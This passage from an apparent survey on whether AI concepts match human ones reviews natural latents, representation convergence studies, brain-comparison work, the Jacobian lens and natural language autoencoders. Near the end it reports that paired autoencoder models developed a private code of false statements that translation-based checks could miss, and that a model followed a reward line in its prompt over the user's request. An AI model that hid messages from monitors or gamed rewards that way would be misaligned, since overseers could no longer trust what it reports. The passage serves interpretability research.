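People and machines might share concepts because they learn about the same world. A system will probably predict what happens in a forest better if it has a concept of a tree. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form because the structure of the world favours it. Ruthenis's plan for a readable world-model relies on such concepts.

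The hypothesis combines three claims, and each could be true even if the next is false:

- A short summary of a thing is usually enough to predict its effects at a distance. A sailor needs to know where a lighthouse is and how it flashes, but not the arrangement of its bricks.
- Different learners find the same summaries, even if they have different designs and learn from different examples.
- Human concepts are among these summaries.

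The claim about human concepts matters most for interpretability and is also the easiest to doubt. "Tree" and "temperature" are good candidates for natural abstractions. "Weed" is a worse one, because a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want, and a botanist from another planet would have no reason to group dandelions with bindweed. A language model may still learn the concept, because it is trained to predict text written by people, including gardeners. Agreement between people and language models is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than agreement between people and a system that had never encountered human language.

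### Natural latents and translation

A latent is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are expressible in terms of another agent's. They divide the observations into parts, and call a latent "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, each part gives no further information about the others.
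- **Redundancy.** Any one part is enough to work out the latent.

With two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, the conditions are:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Here H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one part. The temperature of a gas in a closed container roughly meets both conditions, because a thermometer in any corner gives the same reading, and the motions of molecules in distant corners are unrelated apart from the temperature they share.

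#### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, which is 70% heads, and treats the first 500 flips as one part and the last 500 as the other. Each half should contain about 350 heads, give or take 10 or so. The estimated bias might be 0.69 from one half and 0.71 from the other. The information about the bias is redundant because either half gives nearly the same estimate.

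The bias also mediates between the halves. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 350 heads in the first half has good reason to expect about 350 in the second. But someone who already knows that the bias is 70% would expect about 350 anyway, and would learn nothing about the second half from the first.

This works only if the parts are large. A single flip gives almost no information about the bias, so the redundancy condition fails badly if each flip counts as a separate part.

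Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, watch the same flips. Alice's latent is the bias. Bob has no concept of bias. He keeps a list of the first 500 results and predicts the rest from it. His list satisfies the mediation condition trivially, because someone who has the list learns nothing new by seeing the first half again. Alice can calculate her latent from Bob's by counting the heads, but Bob can't recover his list from hers, because a bias of 0.7 doesn't determine the order of the flips.

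Wentworth and Lorell prove that, in general, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use to explain how the two parts are related. This is because Alice's latent is information that both parts contain, and everything the parts have in common must pass through Bob's latent. If both agents use natural latents, they can translate in both directions.

The paper also proves that no other latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use the first part itself as his latent, as he did with his list, or he can use the second part. So Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part on its own determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

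The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results occasionally differ because the coin may be almost fair, so knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. (A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty.) The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

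#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that both agents divide the observations into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them, and that each agent's latent fully explains the relationship between the parts. People would like to understand a superhuman system partly because it predicts things they can't. The theorem doesn't apply in those cases, where people have the most to learn, because the agents' predictions differ. It can still apply where their predictions match.

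Natural latents also don't always exist. The heights of two sisters are correlated, and their genes and upbringing explain why, but nobody can work out a family's genes and upbringing from one sister's height. No latent satisfies both conditions in this case, so translation isn't guaranteed.

Even where a translation exists, people may not be able to find it. Bob's latent might be a list of a billion numbers, and the function that extracts Alice's concept from it might be extremely complicated. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. An update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* also reports a fatal flaw in their attempted proof that this simple version of the theorem loses no generality.

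The theorem does not show that minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related, which suits a system that can pass on only a little information at a time. It is also the most information that every part contains by itself, which suits a system that must not rely on any single input. These intuitions are reasonable but need testing on real learners.

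### Whether networks agree with each other

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, photographs and text correspond to the shadows, and both come from the same world.

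Researchers can compare two networks by checking which items have similar activations in each. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the lists have different lengths and their positions have unrelated meanings. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the original test by giving 1,024 pictures to a vision network and their captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest activations in the vision network, and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model. They then counted how many of those ten pictures had their captions among the ten captions. If the networks had nothing in common, about 1% would match by chance.

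The overlap was greater for more capable language models, which is the main evidence for the hypothesis. But the best score Huh and colleagues reported was only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

#### Correcting for the size of the models

Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items, and these had also seemed to show convergence. Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why these measures favour large models. With a fixed number of items, networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers get higher scores, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper network has more chances to score well by luck.

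To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures, then looked for the best match again. They repeated this many times and counted only the part of the real score above the level that about 95% of the shuffled scores fell below. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability.

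| Measure of similarity | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of similarities among all items (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Fit after rotating and rescaling one set of activations (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The evidence for global convergence became much weaker, while the evidence about close neighbours hardly changed. The networks agreed on which items were close together, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They called it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

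The correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that some layers have much higher chance scores than others. If researchers correct only the best match, the layer with the highest chance score can determine how much they subtract, even if the real match is at a different layer. In the LLaMA family of language models, this changed the trend from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, the corrected score still rose with the language model's size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

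A low global score need not mean that two networks have learned different things. Suppose both networks rank every pair of items in the same order of similarity, but one squeezes the large distances together. They would share every nearest neighbour and still differ on the global measure. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens to two idealised networks that learn the same relationships with different training objectives.

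In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap in nearest neighbours collapsed when they used up to a million pairs but still looked at only ten neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the test becoming stricter as pictures are added. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a cat may be other animals, but among a million they will be cats in much the same pose, which a caption that only mentions a cat can't reveal. The overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures. The evidence therefore supports agreement about broad groupings much better than agreement about fine distinctions.

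### Why agreement between machines is not enough

Two networks can group the same pictures together for different reasons. One might put photographs of cows close together because of the animals, and the other because of the grass behind them. In a related philosophical objection, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a strong enough criterion for what a representation is about, and so may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

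Networks can also share a concept with each other but not with people. If a training set's photographs of a product tend to carry the same seller's watermark, many networks may learn to recognise the product by the watermark. They would agree with each other, but a person looking for the product itself would be using a different concept. Networks also typically learn by similar methods from overlapping data, without people's small working memory, and these shared traits could lead them away from human concepts too.

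Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, go further and argue that two systems could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. They also mention an opposing view, the Universal Representation Hypothesis, which holds that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If this hypothesis is right, agreement between machines is some evidence of agreement with people, but testing it requires comparing machines with people.

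### Comparing models with human judgements

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared people's concepts with those of 77 language models, which had between 100 million and 42 billion weights. They asked each model about 35,000 questions comparing 128 everyday objects, such as "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" They used each model's answers to place the objects on a map with 30 dimensions, where similar objects are close together. They then compared this map with one based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, who had picked the odd one out of three objects.

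Larger models tended to agree more with people (a correlation of 0.45), but agreement correlated more strongly with scores on BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (0.74), and on a test of general knowledge (0.71). The researchers repeated the main analysis with words for emotions and got similar results.

However, several open models agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower than its 90.9 on BigBenchHard. FastText, a far smaller and older kind of system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, also agreed remarkably well with people. One strong model isn't enough to show that agreement falls at high levels of ability, but the result suggests that a system can become more capable without becoming more human-like in this respect.

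The best predictor of agreement was whether a model had been through instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches it to follow requests. When Studdiford and colleagues considered all the factors together, size made no clear contribution of its own. Tuning may have raised agreement partly by making models better at answering questions, because the study used the models' answers, not their activations, and a model that answers badly will seem to have muddled concepts. The training text also contains many human comparisons between lions and other animals, so a model could learn the human map by imitation.

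People don't agree perfectly with each other, so it is useful to compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' judgements of sentences that included sarcasm and slang. Even the best models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

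#### Vision networks that improve and become less human-like

Results from vision are less encouraging. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares vision networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. For each network, researchers fit a probe that predicts the neurons' responses to a picture.

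As networks got better at ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, they also got better at predicting the neurons' responses, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the responses. As accuracy rose further, the predictions got worse. A second set of recordings showed a similar reversal. One network from 2023 recognised objects better than people did, but predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

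Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most influenced each network's decision. The best match again explained about half of the variation. Agreement dropped sharply in more accurate networks, which often relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks.

This decline can be avoided. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people did, the networks also became better at predicting the neurons' activity. The task a network learns can affect how closely it matches people, even if nothing else changes. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared networks that had the same design, learned from the same pictures and started from the same random numbers. Some learned to assign each picture to a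 category, while others learned to produce a language model's representation of the scene. The second group matched people's judgements of similarity better.

A network's size has mixed effects too. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compared people and networks on pictures that look unnatural. Larger image generators tended to agree more with people. Among networks that analyse pictures but don't generate them, the correlation between size and agreement was 0.38 for distorted faces and −0.11 for incorrect lighting.

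#### Language models and the brain

Researchers use a similar method to compare language models with human brains. They record brain activity while people read or listen to text, give the same text to a model, and predict the recordings from the model's activations. As with any probe, a good prediction does not show that the model uses the same concepts as people.

The match seems to improve early in training and then stop improving. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 stages of training. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), its results show that the match peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then levelled off or declined, although training continued to 300 billion. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which 100 million words, which a child could realistically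 encounter, were enough for an almost maximal match. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports the same pattern for size. Models with 3 billion weights did as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, and those with 1 billion did clearly worse.

By contrast, *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the match keeps rising as models get larger and read more context. The choice of models may explain part of the conflict, since a comparison that includes very small ones will show a rise even if the match does not improve beyond 3 billion weights.

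A model's match to brain recordings can stop improving without the model moving away from human concepts. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the match followed a model's command of grammar and other patterns of language more closely than its ability to use language for reasoning or to get things done. The recordings come largely from brain areas that process language, which do only part of a person's thinking. Once a model has learned the patterns these areas respond to, whatever else it learns may not show up in the comparison.

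The resemblance between language models and brain recordings seems to reflect something useful. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained some models to lose this resemblance while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than a comparison group that kept the resemblance.

### Whether better models are easier to understand

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, conjectured that networks become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder to understand beyond it. Evan Hubinger described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah confirmed that the account was accurate.

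Very simple models are easy to understand because they contain so little. Somewhat larger ones are confusing. Olah's explanation was that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use muddled substitutes. More capable models should have clearer concepts, and Olah found the vision network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the earlier and weaker AlexNet. He expected the concepts of models that surpass human ability to remain clear but become increasingly alien. In a comment, he added that such concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who learned them, but would take more and more effort to learn.

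Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, had expressed a similar expectation a few months earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He argued that a system trained on a narrow task can exploit features that people ignore because they are useless for anything else. A system that has to handle a wide range of situations would need more general concepts, such as objects, causes, agents and deception. Shah thought that systems would eventually go beyond human concepts, but would probably pass through them first. He said this was partly raw intuition.

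The rise in agreement among the language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested fits both predictions. The decline in vision networks fits Olah's curve only superficially. In the main comparison, the decline began at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, well before networks matched people at the task. A watermark is also a shortcut that works on some photographs and fails elsewhere, rather than an alien concept that would reward years of study. Shah expected such shortcuts from narrow training.

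Linsley and colleagues found that, among the more accurate vision networks, those with more diverse training data were no closer to the monkeys' neurons. This may not count against Shah, because all the networks in this analysis, including those first trained on broader data, finished their training on the narrow task of ImageNet. A fairer test would use capable networks that skipped that last stage.

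Similarity to people is also an imperfect measure of how easy a system is to understand. People worked out the method of the network that adds on a circle, although nobody adds that way. Conversely, Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post a year later, pointed out that people have concepts that other people easily understand but that neuroscientists still struggle to recover from the brain's wiring and chemistry. A network could likewise contain ordinary concepts in a form that researchers can't decipher.

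Filan also doubted the evidence from InceptionV1. Researchers often identified what a neuron represented by generating a picture that activated it as strongly as possible. If they let the search range widely enough, it produced bizarre, unrecognizable images. He took this as a sign that they did not really understand what the neurons represented.

The similarity studies provide even less evidence about concepts beyond human ability. They compare models with people on things that people already have concepts for, such as lions and banjos, and there is little reason to expect a superhuman system to represent those differently. It could match people on all 128 objects and still have thousands of unfamiliar concepts about proteins or prime numbers. To test that part of Olah's conjecture, researchers would have to teach people the concepts of increasingly capable systems and measure how much effort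 it took.

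## Reading a language model's concepts as words

People can't learn a network's concepts until someone has put them into a form that people can study. For language models, words are the obvious form, because these systems already produce them. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two ways of turning a language model's activations into text. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder gives a few short paragraphs. Unlike probing, neither method requires researchers to choose a concept in advance.

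### The Jacobian lens

A language model keeps an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and each layer updates it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. An activation from the middle of the network can't be translated into tokens as readily, because the remaining layers have not yet transformed it.

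Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build a translation by measuring which tokens an activation tends to make the model output, now or later in the text:

1. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in a middle-layer activation would change each number in the last layer's activations, at the same position and at every later one. The resulting table of effects is called a Jacobian.
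2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 different texts, which leaves one table for each layer.
3. To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table and then by the model's own table of token scores. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words.

In symbols, the averaged table J and the scores for an activation h are:

J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t), over all texts and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

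scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the model's table of token scores, "norm" is a rescaling the model normally applies before using W, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the vocabulary only three words. Multiplying W by J gives each word a pair of numbers, say (1.0, 0.2) for "spider", (0.6, 0.4) for "web" and (−0.5, 0.3) for "piano". Without the rescaling, the activation (3, 1) scores 3 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2 for "spider", 2.2 for "web" and −1.2 for "piano", so the list would read "spider, web, piano". Each word's pair also defines a direction that researchers can use to add the word's concept to an activation or remove it.

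The averaging separates a concept from how the model uses it in any one text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the concept "spider" pushes the model towards the answer "8". It has that effect in few other texts, so the effect should mostly average out, while the push towards the word "spider" recurs. An older method, the logit lens, omits the Jacobian and applies the last layer's table directly to earlier activations. It works well near the end of the network but often gives unreadable lists in earlier layers.

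Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's Claude models. The lists were mostly noise in the first third of its layers and predicted the next token in the last few. In the layers between, they often contained words that were in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was at the top of the list. When a larger model, Opus 4.5, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top in the order the calculation requires.

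### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the model to test whether it uses the concepts on the list. They measured how strongly an activation pointed in the direction for each of two words, exchanged the two values and left everything else unchanged.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was not in the prompt, but it appeared on the list in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this, the swap produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

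The direction for "spider" could have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model apparently used "spider" before it computed "8".

A concept should also be reusable. The researchers tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. Across 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present on the list before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or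 store them in directions that do not match the words for them.

These results come close to what Ruthenis means by an autosymbolic world-model, since the model can retrieve a concept and combine it with whatever the task requires. But they concern only the part of each activation that lies in the J-space, which is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the activations that can be built from a few word directions, usually up to 25. This part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations at any layer.

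The J-space has much more influence than its size suggests. The researchers split the model's representation of each of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, with a median of 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another sport. Using the part inside the J-space put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside it. This influence may come from later layers, which at their peak amplify the word directions about ten times as strongly as random ones.

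### What a model can do without its J-space

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish without stating the language. They swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" and set different tasks. Typical answers were:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
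| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Check whether the language changes partway (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was on the list during all of these tasks, including those that the swap did not affect. The model must have another representation of the language that keeps its writing in Spanish, and swapping the word does not change that representation.

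Some information stays off the list until the model needs to report it or reason with it. To continue a text with line breaks, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line. No numbers appeared on the list while it did this, and changing the number directions did not change where it broke the line. But when the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

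Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's contents by deleting the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step almost to zero. The model could still write fluently, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions. But it became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets, so the damage extended beyond obvious reasoning problems. On mathematics problems, the model did much better if it wrote out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results in place of the J-space.

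A person who reads the list can therefore follow some of what the model reasons with, but sees little of what keeps its Spanish grammatical. Similarly, native speakers can say which language they are speaking but can't state the rule for shortening "want to" to "wanna".

### The comparison with conscious thought

Gurnee and colleagues took their idea from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. According to the theory, specialised, unconscious processes do most of the brain's work. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" that all these processes can read, and people are conscious of that information.

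Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed this theory, to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they accept that the J-space is an analogue of the human workspace and call its discovery a landmark. They agree that the model can report the J-space's contents, use them flexibly and broadcast them widely, while routine processing happens elsewhere.

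Dehaene and Naccache are less sure about how information enters the J-space. When people see a very faint image, it tends either to reach consciousness or to fade away, with little in between. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the first draft by Gurnee and colleagues had not shown a similar jump between two outcomes in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the activations for two countries and put the result in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Early layers preserved the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activation settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache treat this as progress, but still write that the jump "remains to be fully demonstrated".

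They also thought that about 25 active words was a lot, because people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. However, many of the words describe the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two at any layer. Other differences are clearer. The brain sustains a conscious thought through loops of activity, but in a language model, signals pass through the layers once for each token. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations.

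The commentary's discussion of symbols is the part most relevant to whether people can understand a model's concepts. In the J-space, a few words are strongly active and the rest hardly at all. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a continuous system would show this "spiky" pattern if it were imitating discrete symbols. If the J-space is doing this, a model's concepts may come in separate pieces, at least in the part it reasons with. This would not settle whether small pieces come from the structure of the world, because the J-space also has a limited capacity and the model learned from text written by people.

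### Limits of a list of words

The Jacobian lens can directly detect only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, and many concepts don't. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, gives the example of a model that splits numbers into digits. Such a model probably has a concept of twenty-two but no single token for it. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the method to some longer phrases.

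Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds on a circle, and two junior researchers tried the lens on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes Chinese phrases that express more in one token than most English words do. On ambiguous sentences, the lens's list included Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". In an example the researchers chose, the model normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but praised the nutritional value of eggs when they weakened these phrases. This preliminary evidence suggests that English-based lists miss some of a model's concepts because English has no single token for them.

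Nanda finds the main claims convincing and says his team replicated them, but experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed while those on multilingual prompts and spelling mistakes worked. He thinks the failures may be due to his team's errors or a weaker model. On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping that step had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more. He suspects the questions were too easy and that the model linked pairs such as France and Paris directly. So the evidence that models reason through a middle step in the J-space still comes mainly from Claude.

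The method is at least cheap to test elsewhere. Nanda notes that ten texts give almost as good an averaged table as a thousand.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words also leaves out how the words are related. If it contains "dog", "man" and "bite", the reader doesn't know who bit whom. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole sentences.

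An autoencoder compresses information and then tries to restore it. In this case the compressed form is English text. The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The **verbaliser** receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt, and writes a description of it.
- The **reconstructor** sees only the description, and tries to work out the original activation from it.

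Training aims to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, the quantity to minimise is:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The researchers report success as the share of variance explained, which compares L with the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation:

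variance explained = 1 − L / (error from always guessing the average)

For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gave an error of 0.15, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

Plain copies of the model did not work. The verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short pieces of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" when it predicted the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to write these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

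In the second stage, the verbaliser wrote its own descriptions, with no examples to copy, and training rewarded those that led to a good reconstruction. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. A penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from its initial writing style. Variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also became somewhat more informative. For Opus 4.6, the share of correct answers based on the descriptions rose from 83% to 86% on one set of questions about the text the model had read.

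The method has led to at least one discovery that researchers could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. A probe for Russian would also have worked, but only if someone had thought to look for Russian.

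#### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing the text would change what the model did. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description at the end of the first line, before the model began the second, already mentioned a rabbit.

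The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts gave odd results, such as a mouse in the house of a cat.

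When the researchers entirely replaced the real activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes. In Opus 4.6, the plan may be in a different layer or spread over several words, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate.

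The edit shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a direction that makes the model write about mice. This is useful, but it would be possible even if the original description were wrong. A second experiment produced a result that is harder to explain if the description was wrong. The researchers asked for an odd number, but the prompt included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model gave even numbers. When they edited the description so that even numbers carried a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. The researchers conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward.

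*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker interpretation, in which the edit may simply have given the model new information, as a sentence in the prompt would have done. The experiment would then show that the activation influences the choice of number, but not whether it represents a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer. The result is also fragile, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the underlying behaviour in the public version of the model.

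### What good reconstruction proves

If the reconstructor can recover an activation from a description, the description must contain information about the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that the description still need not be true, because a text can identify something without describing it correctly. A waiter told to bring the bill to "the champagne at table four" may find the right person even if that person is drinking sparkling water. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their training objective requires the text to be readable or to be related in meaning to the activation.

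#### False details

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was right more often than the details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One AI system answered questions using only the autoencoders' descriptions, and another checked the descriptions against the original text.

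| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | Real continuation picked out of ten | Claims without support in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A reader could therefore predict a lot from descriptions even though at least three-quarters of their claims had no support. For the text "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", for example, the description correctly indicated that someone's real name had just come up, but then gave three different names, all wrong. That is enough to recognise the text among others, but it would have misled someone who wanted to know the name.

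The judge checked each claim against the text, so the last column does not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. A correct claim about something the model had inferred would have counted as unsupported if the text did not imply it. Nobody knows how often claims about the model's processing are true, because there is usually no independent record to check them against. The false names are a reason to doubt those claims too.

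More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, reconstruction improved and the descriptions became more useful for prediction, but unsupported claims and faults in the writing also increased. They cite another study in which autoencoders that began from different kinds of description reached similar reconstruction accuracy, although their explanations were not equally plausible. This is strong evidence that a reconstruction score is a poor measure of whether an explanation is true.

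#### Which words the reconstructor relies on

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined why false details go unpenalized. He took descriptions from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. The real share is probably higher, because the test also often missed topics known to be in the activation. The reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist of the description.

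The activation may not contain the details. Probes that Dingeto trained on the same activations were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. A verbaliser that has learned to write detailed descriptions may fill in the missing details with guesses.

More worryingly, the two models may develop a private code. Dingeto found this in small artificial tests where he knew exactly what each activation should contain. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser learned to make certain false statements that the reconstructor used as signals. A second reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser mostly failed to detect these signals.

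Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction suffered only slightly, so they found little evidence of a code. Their test would catch a code that depended on word order or unusual phrasing, but it could miss the kind Dingeto found. If the models had come to use "the text mentions a king" as a signal for something else, a good French translation would still mention a king, so the signal would survive. A better test would use a separately trained reconstructor.

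#### What the descriptions leave out

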